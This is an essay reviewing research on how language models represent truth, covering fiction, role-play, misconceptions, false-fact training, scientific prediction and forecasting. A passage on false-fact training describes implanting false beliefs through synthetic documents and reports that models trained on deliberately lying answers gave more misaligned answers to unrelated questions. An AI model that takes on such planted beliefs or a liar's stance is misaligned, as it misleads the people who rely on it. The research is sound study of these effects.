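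Dies and colleagues retrained the probe with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true, then measured what share of real truths it no longer classified as true. This share was typically below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for definitions. The result shows that a simple boundary can include fiction without excluding many facts. It is weak evidence that models distinguish fiction from fact, because only the probe had changed, and its new training examples still included real truths labelled as true.

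The other experiment tested the models' answers. Each model received 100 fictional or invented statements and then judged whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of facts that models accepted without these statements but not after them.

| Statements in the list | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real statements | 51% | 49% |
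| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

All the lists contained the same number of statements, so the number can't explain why invented statements affected the models more. Perhaps a model that recognises Bikini Bottom has also learned how the cartoon relates to real geography and can disregard the list. With a list of unknown cities, it has no such knowledge to draw on and may treat the next city as invented too. The experiment can't confirm this, because it counts "false" and "neither" together. Many of the facts that models stopped accepting were also obscure or ambiguous, such as that Lima is in the United States, which is true only of Lima, Ohio.

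### Truth signals during role-play

Dies and colleagues changed the probe while leaving the models' internal states alone. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did the opposite, keeping a probe fixed and changing the text before a question. They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an assistant model from Google. For yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, they supplied both answers in turn and recorded the model's internal state at each. A probe learned to give correct answers a high score φ and incorrect ones a low score. They summarised its results as

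margin = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. A negative margin means that the probe's scores favour the incorrect answers.

The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science, so the probe may have been detecting which answer fit the context. They then trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions to find a direction that tracked the facts in both cases.

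With this improved probe, they had the model process existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers changed similarly.

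| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

In a third conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal reversed each time the speaker changed. The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adopting a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. The 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it used the conversation less.

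Stories moved the model's truth signal much less than role-plays did. The signal hardly moved after the model had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma.

This may depend on when the question was asked. In the story tests, the user asked it after the story had ended, so the model was answering as an assistant, whereas in the role-plays the role was still in progress. Lewis would distinguish asking whether people live inside the sun from asking whether they do in the story. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model represents while predicting the story. Researchers could test this by having a character ask the same question halfway through.

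The study is also limited by its small number of conversations. The researchers read the signal after supplying an answer, so they couldn't easily tell whether it influences what the model says. When they altered a related signal before the answer, a change that normally pushed the model towards "yes" pushed it towards "no" on chakra questions after the chakra conversation.

### One real world or many

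A text predictor could represent fiction in two ways. It might have a single model of the real world and record how each story departs from it. Or it might model many worlds, including the real one, and use the context to choose between them.

Sharing information between stories takes much less storage. Suppose 1,000 novels are set in London, and each depends on 500 facts about the city but changes ten of them. Storing a separate London for each novel would take 500,000 facts, while storing the city once and adding each novel's changes would take 10,500. General facts stayed stable in Lampinen and colleagues' role-plays, which also suggests that a new context doesn't replace everything.

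But a shared store might contain whatever writers usually take for granted, much as in Lewis's Analysis 2, rather than a model of reality. Many fantasies share fire-breathing dragons, and novelists share assumptions about detectives. To mark some of the store as real, a model needs clues about which texts are reliable. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that a model could group truthful and untruthful statements with the help of a few explicit labels, for example from fact-checking websites. Encyclopedia articles that describe a city as fictional could also provide such labels.

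Stories within stories are a problem for the idea that context selects one world at a time. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is "duke of every blasted thing". In the song, Dave is lying. Lewis admits that he can't explain why pretending to be a man who pretends to be a duke differs from pretending to be a duke. A model predicting what the other stockmen say to Dave has to represent both his boast and his actual position, because their mockery depends on the difference.

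The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found would favour many worlds if the model had no other truth signal. But a model could have one signal for what is true in the present context and another for what is true in reality. Maia-2, the chess network that Jiao and colleagues studied, still represents a threat when it predicts that a novice will overlook it. Researchers could train a probe on many stories and role-plays to look for a signal that tracks real facts throughout. If they found one, and changing it altered the model's factual answers after a story ended, that would favour a single model of reality. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence for many worlds, because the probe might have missed it.

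Another test would train a probe only on true and false statements about the real world, then apply it to statements about fiction, such as "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific" and "Bikini Bottom is in the Sahara." If the probe classified both as untrue, even in the middle of a *SpongeBob* story, the signal it detects would probably be tracking what is true in the real world. If the probe separated them as sharply as it separates real-world truths from falsehoods, the signal would be tracking what is true in whichever world the text describes.

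The most direct test would be to change a fact and see where the change spreads. Researchers could train a model on invented news reports that Paddington station has closed and that trains to the west now leave from Euston, while keeping the change out of all the fiction in the training text. They would then have the model continue new stories about present-day detectives. If the detectives went to Euston, the model would be using the same knowledge of London for stories and factual predictions. If they kept going to Paddington, it would be using separate knowledge for fiction. Stories about Victorian detectives would provide a control, since Holmes should leave from Paddington in either case.

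## Errors and disagreement among writers

Writers of non-fiction get facts wrong and contradict one another. A text predictor has to predict what both mistaken and accurate writers will say, so it may not need to learn who is right.

### Truth as a common cause

The truth is a common cause of what many writers say, which is one argument that a model needs to learn what is true in order to predict their writing. People who have never met agree that Lima is the capital of Peru because it is, whereas those who get it wrong may name any of several cities. A model can therefore store one account of the facts and each writer's departures from it, which takes less space than storing every writer's claims separately.

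Suppose 1,000 writers each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Each writer gets 10% of the answers wrong, independently of the others. Recording all the answers one by one takes 100,000 bits. Storing the correct answers once takes 100 bits, and recording which of the writers' answers are wrong takes an average of 0.47 bits per answer, for a total of about 47,000 bits. If half the writers are wrong 2% of the time and the other half 18%, recording which group each writer belongs to adds one bit per writer but reduces the total to about 42,200 bits.

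The stored answers are the ones most writers give, and the calculation doesn't require them to be true. They match the truth here only because writers' errors are rare and independent.

### When most writers share a mistake

Some mistakes are very common. Suppose 70% of writers who mention knuckle cracking repeat the misconception that it causes arthritis. The best prediction for an unknown writer gives the misconception a probability of 0.7, with an average loss of 0.88 bits. A predictor that has also learned the truth can't improve on this, because the next words depend on what the writer believes.

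Knowing the truth helps a predictor only where other text depends on it. Suppose 90% of medical studies of the question report no increase in arthritis. A predictor that applied the general public's opinion to these studies would have an average loss of 1.61 bits on the result, compared with 0.47 bits for one that gave "no increase" a probability of 0.9. But a predictor could learn separately what studies report and what the public says, without marking either as true. A single account of the facts becomes more useful as more kinds of text, such as patients' records and advice to pianists, depend on it.

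The truth can also help a predictor to classify writers. Suppose 20% of writers are well informed and repeat a given misconception 10% of the time, while the rest repeat it 85% of the time. The overall rate is still 70%. If a writer has rejected one misconception, the probability that they will repeat the next falls to 40%, and after two rejections it falls to about 18%. A predictor therefore becomes more accurate by learning which answers tend to come from the same writers, but it needn't learn which group is right. The figures would be the same if the 20% were conspiracy theorists who shared an unusual set of errors.

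### Training on contradictory answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

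Random errors make it easy to overestimate a network's preference for the truth. If half the solutions are correct and the other half are spread over twelve different errors, the correct solution is far more common than any single error. A network that merely copied these frequencies would usually give the right answer. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every possible error and calculated

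share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(each possible error)].

A network that only copies frequencies would prefer the correct solution in 50% of pairs. When the errors were random, the network with 86 million parameters preferred it in 59% of pairs, and smaller networks showed no preference for correct solutions. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was about 49% at 86 million parameters and stayed close to 50% in networks of up to 3 billion. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the network preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

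Ordinary text gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. The networks showed no preference for the original paragraphs. A consistent substitution preserves most of the relations among the words, so the text contains little evidence of which version is false.

These results support part of the common-cause argument, since models somewhat favored the truth over scattered errors but usually not over consistent ones. They don't show that models favor the truth because it takes less storage. Krestnikov made the false rule progressively longer, which should have strengthened the preference for the correct answer, and it didn't. He withdrew his earlier claim that compression was the mechanism. Models also favored the truth over one consistent false rule, for reasons he couldn't explain.

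### Popular misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) give the best-known evidence that text predictors repeat shared mistakes. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. Most of the models they tested were base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

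Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Part of the small models' advantage came from saying little, because the researchers counted evasive answers as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose among fixed answers. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so confusing wording doesn't explain the trend either.

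The researchers also gave GPT-3 instructions that encouraged it to be truthful, since it might answer better when imitating a better-informed character. This raised the share of its answers that were true to 58%, compared with 94% for a person. But only 21% were both true and informative, about the same as without the instructions, so the gain came mostly from answers that avoided the question. This experiment gives little support to the idea that GPT-3 had the right answers and was only imitating people who didn't.

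The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and scores seem to improve with size even among base models. Assistants still do much better than base models of similar ability, so assistant training evidently changes which answer a model gives by default. Wei, Kim and colleagues had already found in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) that performance on other tasks could get worse with size and then recover in still larger models.

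Better prediction could cause such a reversal. Lin and colleagues put ordinary trivia questions and answers before each test question. A weak predictor might continue with whatever people most often say about mirrors, while a stronger one could infer from the trivia answers that the writer is well informed, and so give a superstition a lower probability. Newer models may also have learned from articles correcting these misconceptions, or from the test itself.

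High scores on the multiple-choice version warrant some caution. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used only features like this, without the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Removing the most revealing pairs of answers hardly changed the ranking of 14 models, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain most of the differences between them.

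### Truthfulness as a trait of groups of writers

Nitish Joshi and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model could learn a general distinction between true and false statements by learning which writers tend to be right. If accurate writers share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can group them and predict that a member of the group will also be accurate on a new subject.

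The researchers tested the idea on equations produced by artificial writers. Each operation had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful writer would usually complete "3 op 2 =" with 5 and an untruthful one with 1. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on these equations, each labelled with its writer. For some writers, the training data included only three of the four operations, and the researchers tested how the network completed those writers' equations with the fourth.

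When the other writers formed a truthful group and an untruthful one, the network gave true answers for a new writer who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had not. In another version, each of the other writers was truthful about a different pair of operations, with little overlap. The network then gave mostly false answers even for the most truthful new writer, because the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about the fourth operation.

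The network also represented answers that it didn't give. For the least truthful writer, probes could read the true answer from the network's internal states 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time, compared with 48% and 25% for answers to unrelated operations. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects one based on the writer.

However, nothing in these equations determined which meanings were "true", and swapping the labels would have left the training text unchanged. The experiment shows that a network can learn that there are two groups of writers, but not how it would identify which group is right. In ordinary text, measurements and the outcomes of events could provide that information.

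Their evidence from ordinary language comes from Alpaca, an early assistant rather than a base model. Training it on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its score on factually unrelated ones from 39% to 74%. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, the same training raised its score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error. Training it on false answers lowered that score to 31%, which is better evidence of a general change.

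A model can also group statements instead of named writers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. It learned to separate true statements from false ones only much later, when doing so lowered its loss on the statements that followed in the text.

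### Learning which sources to trust

A model that has grouped writers by reliability could also learn more from the reliable ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia-2.8B, a base model. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the model further on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. They also supplied definitions linking each alias to a famous person.

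Every definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the questions and answers, and those from the other never did. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions and answers. When asked about the new aliases afterwards, it was more likely to answer in line with the source that had been reliable.

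Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for this. The researchers therefore think the first stage changed how the model learns, so that the same kind of training on a new definition has more effect if the source was reliable. The effect was small. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, but it also appeared in a small network trained from scratch.

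A source's overall reliability could outweigh the evidence about a particular claim. In a version of the experiment where the first source was right 95% of the time and the second 5%, the model absorbed the first source's false definitions more than the second's true ones.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the reliable one. They couldn't explain the difference, but it disappeared when they combined the two stages of training.

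"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. A model could therefore treat a group of writers who repeat one another's errors as no less reliable than a group who check their facts, and the researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories might gain credibility this way. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models also prefer the more credible source when a prompt contains conflicting claims, but this doesn't show that they learned more from such sources in training.

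### Training on documents that assert false facts

Researchers have also trained models on many documents that agree on something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had language models write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents for each false claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers mixed these documents with as many ordinary web pages and trained an assistant model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on the mixture.

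The model often treated the false claims as true. It used 450°F when writing software for an oven and accounted for the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense changed its answers only slightly. In a test on another model, reasoning for longer made almost no difference.

How deeply a claim took hold depended on how plausible it was. The researchers trained probes on a smaller assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements, some of which they had implanted in the same way.

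| Kind of false claim | Example | Could a probe still tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| A plausible event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
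| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

A model trained on the false inverse cube law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. One possible explanation is that a fact is harder to overwrite when much other text depends on it. The inverse cube law conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, whereas hardly anything depends on where a golfer played. But people also state the correct law of gravity far more often than they state where the golfer played, so repetition alone could explain the difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing facts that writers state equally often but that affect different amounts of other text.

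Training a model on false documents can change its internal signs of truth as well as its answers. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated the internal states of an assistant with 8 billion parameters into the words those states make more likely. When the assistant processed a false claim from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared unusually often. After it was trained on documents that asserted the claim, these words no longer appeared unusually often for that claim, but they still did for other false claims. The training also made the assistant worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones.

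Such damage isn't always due to falsehood. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe of Llama-3 8B gave true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than false ones before the model was trained on false facts, and 0.67 to 0.78 higher afterwards. Training on maths problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, though training on travel-booking conversations left it unchanged. The false facts also affected some claims more than others. After training on the documents about cakes, the probability the probe gave to the false claim rose by 0.38, while the probabilities for related claims hardly changed.

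A model can also repeat a falsehood while still representing the truth. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an instruction-tuned model, on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave similarly wrong answers in free-form responses, but still assigned the correct answer a higher probability when the question came with options. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly a truth probe separated answers of that kind from correct ones. Because these results differ, no single measurement is enough to determine what the model represents.

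The effect of false training text also depends on how the text was produced. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced two sets of training answers for each of 12 recent events, all asserting a false outcome. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave a model a detailed account of a world in which the outcome had happened. They removed the instructions and accounts before training. Both sets taught the model to state the false outcome, but only the second usually led a truth probe to score the false outcome above the real one.

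For 11 of the 12 events, the models trained on the first set also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Among these models, such answers were more common in those that internally retained the truth more strongly. Perhaps the first set reads like the work of a liar and the second like that of a sincere but mistaken writer, and the models learned to continue as one or the other. But the two sets of training text scored about the same on traits such as dishonesty, so this explanation still lacks direct support.

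## Whether a text predictor can know more than the writers did

Some text, such as results sections and election news, records outcomes its writers didn't choose, so predicting that text well means predicting those outcomes. This is the main reply to Sutton's claim that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

A predictor could know more than any one of the writers it learned from by combining what they know or averaging out their mistakes. Predicting something none of them knew, such as the result of an experiment nobody had yet run, would be more surprising. The two abilities overlap, because combining known facts can reveal a new one.

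### Choosing between real and altered results

BrainBench tests whether models can tell which of two versions of a scientific abstract is the real one. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built it from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. For 200 test cases, neuroscientists changed the result in an abstract but not the background or methods. They might replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions. The altered version still had to make sense, so that spotting it would take knowledge of the field.

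The models didn't have to answer a question. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. Perplexity is another way of expressing log loss:

perplexity = 2^(average loss per token in bits).

An average loss of 3 bits, for example, is a perplexity of 8. BrainBench therefore measures text prediction itself.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from neuroscientists in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an abstract raised their score to 66.2%. Base models did slightly better than versions trained as assistants, so assistant training can't explain the models' lead.

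The abstracts might have been in the models' training data. One check was whether a model could easily predict text that an ordinary compression program can't shorten much, which suggests memorisation. The Gettysburg Address fitted this pattern and the test abstracts didn't. But articles that some models had definitely trained on gave much the same results as articles they hadn't, so this check probably can't detect an article that appeared only once in training. As a better check, Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test abstracts, and it also beat the experts.

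The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been relating the result to the rest of the abstract. However, scientists write abstracts after they know the results, so the background may hint at them. If scientists open an abstract by asking why a drug harms memory, they probably found that it does. Researchers could avoid this problem by using study plans that scientists registered before collecting data.

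Models can also do well on BrainBench after learning from text that runs backwards, as *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on neuroscience text in either direction rival or exceed the experts. This is less strange than it sounds, because the probability of a whole text can be calculated from either end:

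P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) = Π P(xᵢ | all later tokens).

An ideal predictor would therefore give an abstract the same probability whether it read the text forward or backward. The backward models show that a network can learn which methods and results go together without reading about an experiment in the order it happened, though they don't show whether it has learned why those methods lead to those results.

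Sutton's distinction is hard to apply when the outcome of an experiment is human behaviour. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between its forecasts and the measured effects was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. A good model of people could be enough to predict such results, so chemistry is a better test of whether a model knows about anything besides people.

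### Predicting results in the laboratory

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all drawn from papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a description in the model's own words. Models got between 14% and 26% right and human experts about 20%, so the models had almost none of the large lead over experts that they had on BrainBench.

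The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on results that they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their predictability or confidence ratings. On BrainBench, by contrast, a model was more likely to be right when the difference in perplexity between the two versions was larger. A model's probabilities may therefore contain information about its reliability that its ratings don't, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

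Newer models can predict some results that nobody has published. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments. In one unpublished task, a model had to rank ten solvents by how well each conducts electricity with a lithium salt dissolved in it. The models could search the web, write programs and run simulations for up to eight hours. One model ran at two effort levels, and 12 of the resulting 13 configurations ranked the unpublished results significantly better than chance.

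These results contradict Sutton's claim if he meant it literally. No person had written down the answers, so the models couldn't have succeeded by repeating them. But on the published experiments, their average rank correlation with the measurements ranged from only 0.23 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0. The researchers had chosen these tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in earlier trials.

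The models' rankings agreed with each other (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). They often assumed that a result would keep rising or falling as one property changed, or calculated a convenient quantity that didn't determine the outcome. Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took about five times as long as at medium effort but didn't raise its score. The models may share these tendencies because they learned from much the same scientific writing.

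### Forecasting events

In forecasting tournaments, participants predict events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. These tournaments often compare AI systems with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. Such comparisons commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters.

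By July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems on the same benchmark, ForecastBench, was no longer statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were competing with a snapshot from 2024. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the question, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

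The website Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average difference between a team of the best bots and a team of professionals, with a negative score meaning the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
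| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

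A forecasting bot can do well by repeating what people think. For some of its questions, ForecastBench gives the systems the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system that returned the price unchanged would score well without knowing anything the bettors didn't.

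Other ForecastBench questions have no market price to copy, because a program generates them from records such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. The questions suit a system that can quickly look up data and work out how often something has happened before, but answering them well still requires predicting events.

It may be hard for AI to move beyond parity with skilled human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that chance causes most of the remaining error and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. If they're right, parity would reflect how predictable the world is, and wouldn't show that a model trained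 on human writing can't exceed its writers. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be clear within a year or two whether AI stops at the human level.

Conditional questions would be a better test of a world model. One of Alexander's examples is how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A bot can forecast the election from polls and the crash from past prices, but to answer this question it must also estimate how one would affect the other. Alexander says researchers have yet to establish how well AI forecasters do on such questions.

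### Outplaying the players in the training data

A network trained on the games of weak chess players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of Lichess games, showing each network only games by players rated up to a certain limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500.

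The networks outplayed the best players in their training data only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. At the normal temperature, the network chooses each move as often as it predicts a player would. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor used this way can't beat the best player in its training data, assuming that each player is equally likely to have produced any given move. Its expected result is then the average of the players' results. At a temperature near zero, the network always plays its most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

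Lowering the network's temperature removes players' independent mistakes but makes shared ones more frequent. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest divide equally among six bad ones. The network plays the best move 40% of the time at the normal temperature and every time near zero, because only 10% of players choose each bad move. If the other 60% all choose the same bad move instead, the network plays that move 60% of the time at the normal temperature and every time near zero.

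The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that those players' moves were less varied and suggest that this left less to gain from a vote. They describe a player rated 1000 as someone who plays like a 1500 but makes random mistakes, and they think more than random mistakes separates a 1500 from a 2000. To reach 2000, the network would need ideas that most of its players lack. The small network may also have been close to its limit.

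Voting can also combine different people's expertise. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is right about one subject and guesses at random about the others, a low-temperature model can beat all of them on a test covering several subjects. The random guesses are spread across different answers, so the correct answer gets the most votes. But they stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

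This helps explain where models exceed their writers and where they don't. The laboratory rankings in *Science Prediction Universe* shared errors, so averaging them would probably help much less than averaging the same number of rankings with independent errors. Averaging can also fail when most of the forecasters are poor. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the ten best bots.

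### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have trained some models only on text from before 1913 or before 1931. They can use these models to test whether a predictor can discover something new, because people have since found out many things that the writers didn't know. When a model trained on today's text appears to work out a discovery, it may only be repeating it from its training data.

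Some discoveries depended mainly on facts already in print. Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern of the known elements to predict the atomic weight and density of gallium years before anyone isolated it. A model that had read the same chemistry might find the same pattern. By 1913, astronomers had also published evidence that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein explained the extra shift with general relativity in 1915.

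Other discoveries needed new observations. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt published a relation between the brightness of certain stars and how quickly they pulsate. Edwin Hubble later found such a star in Andromeda and used the relation to estimate the distance to it. A model trained on text from before 1913 could have learned the method but not the distance, because the text didn't contain the observation needed to calculate it. If the model couldn't suggest the method, however, it would have failed to use information that was in the text.

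Asking such a model about a later discovery can give away the answer. For example, the question "Does mass bend space?" already contains much of Einstein's idea. A fairer test, adapted from BrainBench, would give the model two descriptions of an experiment from the 1930s, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and compare its log loss on each. Researchers would have to remove later reprints from the training data if their introductions or footnotes mention the discovery. A failure would still be weak evidence that a text predictor can't know more than the writers did, because far less text survives from before 1931 than modern models are trained on.

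### Text that records the consequences of actions

Sutton's other complaint is that written text doesn't show a model what happens when it acts. Transcripts of somebody acting in a simulated environment do show this, since each action is followed by its consequence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could stand in for such environments. In a simulated house, for example, a model would read what an agent had done so far, then predict what the agent would see after opening a drawer. The table shows how often the prediction exactly matched the environment's response.

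| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79% |

Qwen2.5-7B is a small base model, and the researchers trained it further on 40,000 to 70,000 transcripts from each of these environments. Its success therefore doesn't show that ordinary writing had taught it how the environments work. Claude also knew more about the consequences of actions than the gap suggests, because an exact match requires the environment's own wording. Three examples reveal much of that wording, which may be why they helped so much in the text adventures.

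The trained model could also simulate long series of actions. Agents chose actions inside its simulation, and the researchers then repeated those actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, science experiments and text adventures, these actions completed the task 91% to 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. For online shopping the figure was 67%, partly because a shop's search results vary so much.

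The additional training was still text prediction. The model learned to predict the environment's next response, just as a base model learns to predict the next sentence of a novel. But the text now included the results of hundreds of thousands of actions. This suggests that Sutton's objection applies more to what most human writing contains than to prediction as a way of learning.

### What reinforcement learning adds

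Language models in 2026 prove new theorems and solve important open problems in mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives this as one reason he dropped his earlier doubts about AI forecasting. He had thought language models weren't good at producing insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. Systems that begin as text predictors can now find things that no writer of their training text knew.

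These successes don't show how much text prediction contributed, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a model can write many attempts at a problem while a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. The checks add information that the human text didn't contain.

Reinforcement learning also changes which outputs training favors. If a text begins by announcing a proof of a famous unsolved conjecture, the best prediction is probably a flawed argument, because nearly all such texts have been flawed. An ideal predictor would write a flawed proof even if its internal states contained everything needed for a correct one, much as Maia-2 predicts a novice's blunder while representing the threat. Rewarding the model for correct proofs would instead push it toward writing the correct one.

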